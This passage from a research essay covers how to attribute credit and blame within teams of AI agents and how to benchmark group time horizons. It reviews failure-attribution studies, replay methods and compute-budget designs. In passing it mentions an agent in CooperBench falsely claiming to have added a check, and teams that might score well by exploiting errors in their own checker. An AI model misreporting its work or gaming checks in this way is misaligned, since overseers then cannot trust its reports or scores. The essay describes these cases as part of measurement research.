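Because every group had three people, the study compares a person with others who might have filled the same place. Removing an agent instead compares the agent with an empty place. The two comparisons can give different results, since a team could be unable to work without a reviewer who is no better than any other reviewer.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones applied a similar idea to existing records in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (2019). They followed authors and inventors from one set of collaborators to another across 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents. They then estimated a citation index for each person that accounts for who the coauthors were.

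Teams had more impact than individuals working alone, but a team's impact depended more on its less-cited members than on its most-cited ones. The team's impact was typically close to the harmonic mean of the members' indices, multiplied by a factor for the advantage of working as a team. For two people with indices of 10 and 40, the harmonic mean is 16, while the ordinary average is 25. Doubling the higher index raises the harmonic mean only to 17.8, while doubling the lower one raises it to 26.7. By this measure, research is closer to what Steiner called a conjunctive task than to a disjunctive one.

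These data cover real work over whole careers, which a laboratory study cannot do. But people choose their coauthors. If a well-known scientist works with students on less ambitious projects and with peers on more ambitious ones, the students' low indices will seem to have lowered the impact of papers that were never likely to attract much attention. Random assignment in the laboratory study rules this out.

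### Replay and substitution

People remember past projects, so a human team can't do the same job twice under the same conditions. With AI agents, developers can start again from an identical copy of the team, and can swap the model behind one agent or leave that agent out. They can also use a method called replay, in which they save the state of a run, return to a particular step, change what an agent did there and let the team continue.

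A single replay is hard to interpret because models can respond differently to the same input. If a team fails one run in five anyway, a fifth of harmless changes will appear to cause a failure when a researcher tries each of them once. Detecting small differences in credit takes many more runs. In the three-agent example, A's and C's Shapley values differ by only 0.05, and 100 runs of each team would leave a margin of error of about 0.08 on that difference. Telling the two values apart would take about 250 runs of each team.

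The number of teams to run is another obstacle. A group of n agents can form 2^n − 1 teams, which is seven for three agents but 65,535 for 16, as many as Carlini used. Researchers can instead sample random joining orders, running the team again as each agent joins. For 16 agents, 200 orders would take 3,200 runs. With success rates near one half, each agent's share would still have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, while an equal share of a 0.8 success rate would be only five points.

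Shapley shares are much easier to calculate when copies of one model fill the same role, because only the number of copies matters. A team of one planner, 12 identical workers and three identical reviewers has 103 possible combinations instead of 65,535. If all 16 agents are interchangeable, each one's Shapley share is a sixteenth of the result. Dividing the credit is then uninformative, and it makes more sense to measure how results change with team size.

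### Finding the mistake that caused a failure

Most research on attribution in agent teams concerns blame for failures. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures by 127 agent systems. For each failure, a model must name the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive mistake.

Under the Who&When rule, a mistake is decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the blame goes to the earliest. Suppose a programming agent introduces a bug and a testing agent then misses it. Fixing either mistake would have saved the project, so measured by loss on removal, each agent is responsible for the whole failure. A Shapley calculation would split the blame equally, while the Who&When rule assigns all of it to the programming agent.

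The definition also assumes that the steps after the correction go right. Someone applying it literally could blame an early mistake that the real team would probably have recovered from, or make no allowance for teams that would have failed again later.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, three experts identified the decisive mistakes by reading the logs and agreeing on an answer, without rerunning the teams. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were initially unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels.

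The table shows how well OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the experts' answers. The ranges cover tests with and without the correct solution to the task.

| What the model had to name | Random guessing | Reading the whole log at once | Reading one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, automatically generated teams | 29.1% | 51.1–54.3% | 26.0–35.2% |
| Agent, hand-built team | 12.0% | 53.4–55.2% | 32.8–34.5% |
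| Step, automatically generated teams | 19.1% | 12.5–13.5% | 15.3–25.5% |
| Step, hand-built team | 4.2% | 3.5–5.3% | 7.0–8.8% |

The best average accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, with different methods. Random guessing would average about 21% and 12%, so GPT-4o was useful for naming the agent but barely better than chance at finding the step.

All the methods correctly identified which member of the hand-built team caused the most failures overall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such totals are a better basis for improving a system than diagnoses of individual failures. This is plausible because random errors in the diagnoses tend to cancel out. But an agent that does most of the work may also make most of the mistakes, so replacing it might not improve the system.

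Later results on the same benchmark are somewhat better. In *DeFA* (2026), a method that reads one step at a time found the right agent in 41 to 47% of cases and the exact step in 22 to 27%. It came within three steps about 60% of the time, but this is easier in the automatically generated teams' logs, which have at most ten steps.

Part of the problem is that experts disagree about the right answer. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), all three annotators chose the same point of failure in 74% of cases. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps each annotator's answer and reasoning, because people with different ideas of how the team should have done the task can reasonably disagree about which step was at fault. A model that matches one expert's label only three-quarters of the time may therefore be as good as another expert.

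A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, does not rely on opinion. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators took successful runs, inserted an error and kept the cases in which the team then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known culprit. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that models now find nearly all the errors in the single-agent runs, so it tests only the multi-agent ones.

Inserted errors give much better evidence of cause than labels do, but they may be easier to find than natural ones. An inserted error is the only thing wrong with an otherwise good run, whereas natural failures often involve mistakes by several agents. High scores on Who&When Pro would therefore not guarantee good diagnoses of real projects.

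### Testing a diagnosis by repair

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test whether a diagnosis fixes the problem, without using labels. A model reads a failed run, chooses one step and proposes a different action. The researchers restore the run to the point just before that step, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue. They do this five times with the new action and five times with the original one, to see how often the agent would have recovered anyway. The score is the difference between the two success rates, so a diagnosis scores 60 percentage points if the agent succeeds four times out of five with the new action and once with the original.

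Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, with 51.3 points across 62 failures in a simulated online retailer. The failed runs were long, averaging 66 steps, and a single change repaired many of them. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better.

The scoring also reveals that earlier benchmarks reward always blaming the last step. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis by Naagarajan and Streif, which found that this guess is correct 67 to 96% of the time on existing suites. Under Canale and Soulis's scoring, which requires the repair to work, a strong model's score fell by 17.1 points when it was forced to change the last step.

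However, Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective repair need not coincide with the original cause. A well-chosen action near the end can rescue a run that went wrong much earlier, so a successful repair does not prove who was to blame.

They also studied single agents and kept only failures that the agent rarely recovered from when restarted. The results therefore provide little evidence about intermittent failures, where luck matters most. Replaying a team would be harder, because the researchers would have to restore every agent's memory, the shared files and any messages in transit. Any live websites the agents had used might also have changed.

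Some failures also require two mistakes together, and changing one step at a time can assign responsibility for them incorrectly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a Shapley calculation to divide responsibility among steps that interact. So far it has been validated on synthetic cases with known answers. These tests show that the method can work, but they don't measure how often it would be right about a real team.

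### Failures that belong to the team's design

Sometimes no agent is clearly at fault. When an agent in CooperBench falsely claimed to have added a check, one could blame the agent for the claim or the scaffold for leaving its partner unable to verify it.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classify failures by type rather than by the agent responsible. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three categories, including disobeying the task's specification, failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input. They applied it to 1,642 records of runs. Expert annotators agreed closely on how to use it, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

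People can agree on the type of failure without knowing its cause. An agent might ignore a colleague because the model is poor at following long conversations, or because the scaffold buried the message among hundreds of others. Changing either the model or the scaffold while keeping the other fixed can separate these explanations. When Cemri and colleagues changed one system's workflow but not its model, success rose by 9.4%, so the model alone did not cause all of the system's failures.

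MAST also leaves out many problems that developers encounter. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures reported on GitHub into 65 types and found that 63% of the cases belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. The exact share depends on how one matches the two sets of categories, and the researchers agreed with the matching in only 36 of the 50 cases they examined individually.

The types of failure also depend on the kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that work for different people and keep some information private. An agent may then be loyal to one person by doing something that counts as a failure for another. Such a team has no single success rate to divide among its members, because the people disagree about what success is.

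### Who gets credit for a team's horizon

The same problem arises when a team of agents achieves a long time horizon. Suppose an old model in a simple scaffold has a horizon of two hours. A new model alone raises it to four hours, a new scaffold alone to three, and both together to 12.

The combined gain is about 2.6 doublings. If the developers change the model first, the model appears to add one doubling and the scaffold the other 1.6. If they change the scaffold first, the scaffold appears to add 0.6 and the model two. The new model therefore represents either seven or 14 months of progress at the 2019–2025 rate, depending on the order of the changes. A Shapley calculation averages the two orders, giving the model 1.5 doublings and the scaffold 1.1, but it doesn't establish which change mattered more.

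Someone who tested only the first and last combinations could not make even this calculation. They could attribute the 12-hour horizon only to the model and scaffold together, not to the new model alone. Team size and human help add two more factors, so testing two settings for each of the four requires 16 combinations. Comparisons of team size also need to use equal amounts of computation.

Most of the large projects of 2026 tested only one combination of model, number of agents and setup. Carlini tried earlier models on his compiler project, but those trials do not show how the newest model would have done with one agent instead of 16, or without the tests he kept improving.

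Human help is particularly easy to undervalue because people tend to measure it in hours. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance for his agents. If they would have failed without it, removing his help would lose the entire result, however small his share of the labor.

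## How a group horizon could be measured

A benchmark for group work could avoid many of these problems if its developers planned their comparisons in advance. They would have to choose tasks, find out how long people take to do them, decide how many agents to run and how much computation to use, and report team size alongside the results.

### Choosing the tasks

For each task, developers should record the critical path as well as the solo time. One person would need 1,000 hours for each of the invented tasks below, but a team could finish some of them much faster than others.

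| Task | Solo time | Critical path | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 unrelated eight-hour repairs | 1,000 hours | 8 hours | 125 |
| The invented software project | 1,000 hours | 200 hours | 5 |
| One mathematical conjecture | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 1 |

The bundle of repairs, like METR's 1,000 mathematics problems, would make a system's horizon look far longer than it is. METR leaves out such tasks, but a benchmark for groups needs work that can be at least partly divided, so its developers have to record how divisible each task is.

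Bundles can also make a system look worse than it is. A system with a 99% chance of success on each repair will complete all 125 only 28% of the time. Developers would notice this if they scored each repair as well as the whole bundle.

To estimate the critical path, two or more experienced people could separately break the task into steps, estimate the hours for each and mark which steps depend on which. Their plans will differ, and it is worth reporting by how much. If a timed team later finishes in less time than the estimated critical path, the estimate was too long. Developers can also give the pieces to people who cannot communicate, join the results and run the tests. If the combined work passes, the task was a bundle of independent pieces. Developers should decide which tools everyone may use before the work starts, because better tools can shorten the critical path, as Carlini's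 test for the Linux kernel did.

The suite also needs some long tasks that are hard to divide and some short ones that are easy to divide. Cotra expects longer projects to divide better, and if every long task in the suite did, nobody could tell whether length or divisibility had helped a team of agents.

Suitable tasks are scarce. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 (2026) has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version. Thirty team projects would be about as many as those 31 tasks, and each would take much longer.

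### Timing human teams

Nobody appears to have timed human teams on long projects for comparison with AI agents, and cost is an obvious reason. Eight people working 160 hours each would put in 1,280 person-hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, one attempt would cost $128,000, and three attempts at each of 30 tasks would cost about $11.5 million. Those 90 attempts would take 115,200 person-hours, 46 times as much human work as METR used for its 2025 suite.

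Measuring speed-up also requires timing engineers who work alone. If the teams' efficiency is 62.5%, a lone engineer would need 800 hours for each project, and one solo attempt per task would add $2.4 million to the cost.

Some of this money would pay for attempts that never finish. On the longer tasks in the 2025 suite, Kwa and colleagues counted 286 successes in 558 human attempts. If teams succeeded equally often, three attempts at each task would yield an average of about 1.5 usable completion times, and three or four of the 30 tasks would have none.

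Developers should not discard the unfinished attempts. Suppose two teams finish a project in 100 and 140 hours, and a third is still working when the developers stop it at 160. The geometric mean of the two successes is 118 hours. Counting the third team's time as 160 hours raises the mean to 131, and the true mean must be higher. With survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for events that have not yet happened when observation ends, developers can use the fact that the third team needed more than 160 hours.

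The usual methods assume that the reason a team stops is unrelated to how much longer the work would have taken. This is true when the team stops at a cutoff that developers set beforehand, but not when it gives up because it is stuck. Developers should therefore pay teams enough to keep working until the cutoff.

They could then also report how often human teams succeed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* says METR has played down its human success rates because its participants had little incentive to complete long tasks. The post argues that comparing AI systems with even these imperfect rates is better than requiring the same success rate at every length. This argument is debatable when the human failures have so many unrelated causes, but it would be stronger for well-paid teams. If human teams finish 60% of their projects by the cutoff, a 50% success rate for agents is close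 to human performance.

The choice of people can change the result more than the averaging method. METR's contractors were many times slower than maintainers at the same repairs, and in a note for METR, Kwa says top engineers would be faster than its usual testers. Teams also differ in how well their members know each other. A reasonable standard would be an existing team that is new to the project. This would preserve METR's practice of timing newcomers to a task without adding the time eight strangers need to learn to work together. Developers should also record who did the steps on the critical path, because only slow work on those steps is sure to delay the project.

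### Records and estimates

Using project records is much cheaper than timing teams. METR (2026) points to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Many people have contributed, so the contest's history gives a rough idea of how much human effort each improvement took. By April 2026, four recent contributions had been credited to AI agents.

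But a list of accepted improvements doesn't record how many hours people worked, and it leaves out the ideas that failed, which also took time. The solutions are also public, so a model may have learned them in training. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern in *AIRA2* about their tests on old machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle.

Experts can estimate the length of any task, including one that nobody has done, but they may all be wrong in the same direction. Developers could limit this risk by timing teams on six of the 30 tasks and asking experts to estimate all 30. Three attempts at each of the six would cost $2.3 million. The developers could then compare the six measured times with the experts' estimates and correct the other 24 estimates accordingly.

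How well this works depends on how consistent the experts' errors are. If the errors have a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 1.8, six tasks would determine the average bias only to within a factor of about 1.9 in either direction, at 95% confidence, even if the team times were exact. Thirty tasks would narrow that to about 1.2. The uncertainty with six tasks is large, but the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's solo horizon already spans a factor of 12. It would therefore be sensible to start with six tasks, and probably a better use of money than timing all 30 before anyone knows whether the design works.

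### Why price is a doubtful substitute

Price may be an unreliable measure of length, though it would be easier to use because companies already pay for finished projects. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance software jobs with payouts totaling more than $1 million, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and how often a model succeeded. Kwa writes in his note that price should be a decent proxy for engineering hours, and that he does not know why OpenAI found no correlation.

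Prices may track hours poorly, because clients also pay for urgency or scarce skills. Hours may also predict success poorly on these jobs, which would be a more serious problem for time horizons themselves. Timing people on a sample of the jobs would help distinguish these explanations.

Even if a job's price perfectly reflected the labor it required, it would not show how long a team would take. At $100 an hour, $128,000 pays for eight people working 160 hours each or one person working 1,280 hours. The SWE-Lancer jobs are also much smaller than team projects. Their average payout is a little over $700, which pays for about seven hours of work at the same rate.

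### Agent counts and budgets

Teams of agents need two kinds of budget. If every team gets the same total computation, the results show whether dividing it among more agents is worthwhile. If every agent gets the same amount, larger teams use more in total, and the results show what a developer with more chips could achieve. One possible design is:

| Agents | Computation per agent with a fixed total | Computation per agent with a fixed share |
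|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 units | 1 unit |
| 4 | 16 units | 1 unit |
| 16 | 4 units | 1 unit |
| 64 | 1 unit | 1 unit |

The two budgets are identical at 64 agents, so there are seven setups to run. Running each of the 30 tasks six times in every setup takes 1,260 runs per model. That is somewhat more than METR launches for an ordinary evaluation, and most of the runs would be far more expensive than METR's.

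Each team also needs a comparison with the same number of agents working separately, each with the same computation. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* gives a way to do this by reusing one pool of single-agent runs. Researchers take every possible group of a given size from the pool and average the groups' best scores. For example, if five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the average is 5.4 for one agent and 7.1 for the better of two. The estimate becomes unreliable as the group size approaches the pool size, because the possible groups then share most of their runs.

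The agents should use their own checker to choose their best attempt, and developers should score that attempt with tests the agents never see. Otherwise, a team could score well by exploiting errors in the checker. Hambardzumyan and colleagues keep three sets of hidden answers: one to guide the search, one to choose the final submission, and one to score it.

Their results show why group work must be compared with separate attempts. In their system, a program hands jobs to up to eight workers, each with its own graphics processor (GPU), and the workers build on earlier solutions. After 72 hours, one worker did better than 63.5% of the human competitors on average, and eight workers did better than 76.0%. Eight workers that always started from scratch reached only 65.2%, so most of the gain came from sharing solutions.

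Separate attempts can also explain much of a team's apparent advantage. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent, four separate agents and a team of four, each with the same total budget. On a programming contest problem, the single agent scored 795,000 on average, the separate agents 964,000 and the team 1,103,000, so just over half of the team's lead over the single agent came from separate attempts. Communication does not explain all of the remaining lead, because the team's agents also periodically discarded their history and restarted from the best solution so far.

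Developers should vary the number of agents separately from the way they group them. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30% on all four tasks where both were tested. Each result is the best team's score, so ten teams have ten chances to do well. The single team's score also fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. This may be a sign of crowding, but there were only one to five runs at each of the larger sizes. The software may also have contributed to the drop, because the shared forum's index listed only new and unread posts at 64 and 100 agents.

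How agents are organized can matter as much as how many there are. In the same experiments, teams of ten did worse under a manager agent than when they shared results directly. On a task about tracing groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5. But Lin's browser project benefited from a hierarchy, so a result for one structure may not carry over to another.

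Agents may also have to share equipment. *AutoScientists* kept the team fixed and used one, two or four GPUs for its experiments. Extra GPUs made the team faster, but less than proportionally, because each experiment took only a few minutes and the agents' reasoning did not speed up. Developers should report this equipment separately from the computation that runs the agents.

### A success surface

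Developers could summarize the results as a surface that gives the probability of success for each task length and team size. A simple version extends METR's formula:

p = σ(β × ln(h/t) + c × L − d × L² + e × L × ln(t/h)), where L = ln(n)

Here t is the task's solo time, n is the number of agents and h is a single agent's 50% horizon. With one agent, L is zero and the formula reduces to METR's. The term c measures the initial benefit of adding agents, d measures how quickly crowding reduces that benefit, and e measures whether teams help more on longer tasks.

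The table uses invented values, with h at 20 hours, β at 0.86, c at 0.6, and d and e at 0.1.

| Solo time | 1 agent | 8 agents | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 64% | 78% | 75% |
| 40 hours | 36% | 59% | 61% |
| 160 hours | 14% | 37% | 46% |
| 50% horizon | 20 hours | 70 hours | 112 hours |

Eight agents do slightly better than 64 on the shortest task and clearly worse on the longest. A report that gave only the 112-hour horizon would show neither this reversal nor the single agent's horizon of just 20 hours.

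Results for single agents on tasks of different lengths are enough to estimate h and β. Estimating c and d requires at least three team sizes, preferably including one so large that adding agents no longer helps. Estimating e requires running small and large teams on both short and long tasks. If developers use large teams only for long tasks, they cannot separate the effect of size from that of length. Adding a term that combines L with the logarithm of solo time divided by critical path would show whether length or divisibility favors larger teams.

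Each combination of budget and scaffold needs its own surface. The formula is also unreliable far beyond the team sizes tested. With the values above, it gives the absurd result that teams of more than about 5,400 agents succeed more often as tasks get longer.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues have fitted a related surface, though their time axis is how long the agents run, not how long people would take:

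score = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

In this formula, t is running time in hours, N is the number of workers, and the fitted parameters include a β that is not METR's slope. For one, two, four and eight workers, the formula explained 98% of the variation in the average scores of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. But it cannot represent crowding, because its predicted score always rises with N. At 72 hours, it predicts about 74 for four workers and 78 for eight, while the measured scores were 76.5 and 76.0. The measured scores have standard errors of 3.4 points, which are too large to confirm or rule out the predicted gain.

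The researchers say that testing only one and two workers leaves the parameters poorly constrained. To predict how eight workers would do with Gemini 3.1 Pro, they had to use the older model's β. Their predictions were typically off by 3.6 points, which is encouraging, but this is a single test with the same scaffold.

The best team size also depends on the model. For a given budget of GPU-hours, the formula gives the highest score when N is the square root of γ × budget / β. At 96 GPU-hours, the best size is seven workers for Gemini 3.0 Pro but three for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A benchmark that used one team size for every model would therefore favor some models over others.

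Developers could refit the surface with team time instead of solo time, using the tasks that have both measurements. If team time predicted the agents' success on tasks left out of the fit better than solo time did, that would support Cunningham's suggestion that team time is a better measure of difficulty.

### One problem and growing populations

A surface based on success or failure shows little about how fast research advances. To measure that speed, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT training more efficient, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Every population would start from the same version of the program, which makes it easier to separate crowding from rising difficulty than it is with historical data.

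However, a fixed period does not by itself separate the two effects, because larger populations get further and so reach the harder ideas sooner. Suppose there is no crowding, so n agents always work n times as fast as one. Suppose also that each doubling of training efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, and that a single agent needs ten hours for the first.

| Agents | Doublings in ten hours | Time to first doubling |
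|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 hours |
| 3 | 2 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 7 | 3 | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| 15 | 4 | 40 minutes |

Fifteen agents make only four times as much progress as one, entirely because the work gets harder and not because of crowding. The last column correctly shows no crowding, because every population has to do the same work to reach the first doubling. Researchers should therefore measure crowding by comparing how long different populations take to reach the same target, and rising difficulty by comparing how long one population takes for successive doublings. They can get both from the same runs if they log progress throughout.

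Agents may also slow down for reasons unrelated to the problem. Tan and colleagues found that their agents made smaller edits as their history accumulated. On the programming contest problem, the team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before it first discarded its history. When agents had stopped making much progress, continuing with the same history improved a team's best score by 1.4%, while restarting from the same solution with an empty history improved it by 9.2%. There were only three runs of each, and the results varied a lot. Still, someone watching only the original run could have mistaken the agents' slowdown for a shortage of good ideas. Repeating the later stages with fresh agents would help avoid this mistake.

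Nobody appears to have published an exact version of Trammell's experiment. The teams of up to 100 agents come closest in size, but they worked on different problems. The closest task is one used by Tan and colleagues, which was to improve how well a small language model performs after five minutes of training. Four separate agents did no better on it than one, and the team that discarded its history did somewhat better than both. But all three setups had the same total budget, and none had more than four agents. *ENPIRE* (2026) measures time to a target, and reports that adding pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable way of controlling a robot.

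Trammell also wants to know how far better coordination tools would raise the number of agents that can work usefully at once. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their findings and had specialized roles produced GPU programs that ran with 1.9 to 27.5% less delay than those from agents working separately. This gives some reason to expect that better tools would help, but researchers would have to test several population sizes with each set of tools to see whether the tools change the point at which crowding begins.

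Researchers would still need a human comparison to turn the experiment's results into a horizon. METR (2026), in a July post on what it calls an "expenditure horizon", warns that AI contributions to such problems are hard to judge against human effort, and that published reports favor successes. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argues that even if one agent is as good as one person, two agents may not be as good as two people. On a very loose reading of the evidence, he estimates that agents in March 2026 could advance optimization problems by about a month of professional effort before they got stuck. To test his claim about pairs, researchers would have to give the same problem to one person, two people, one agent and two agents, and record how long each took to reach the same targets.
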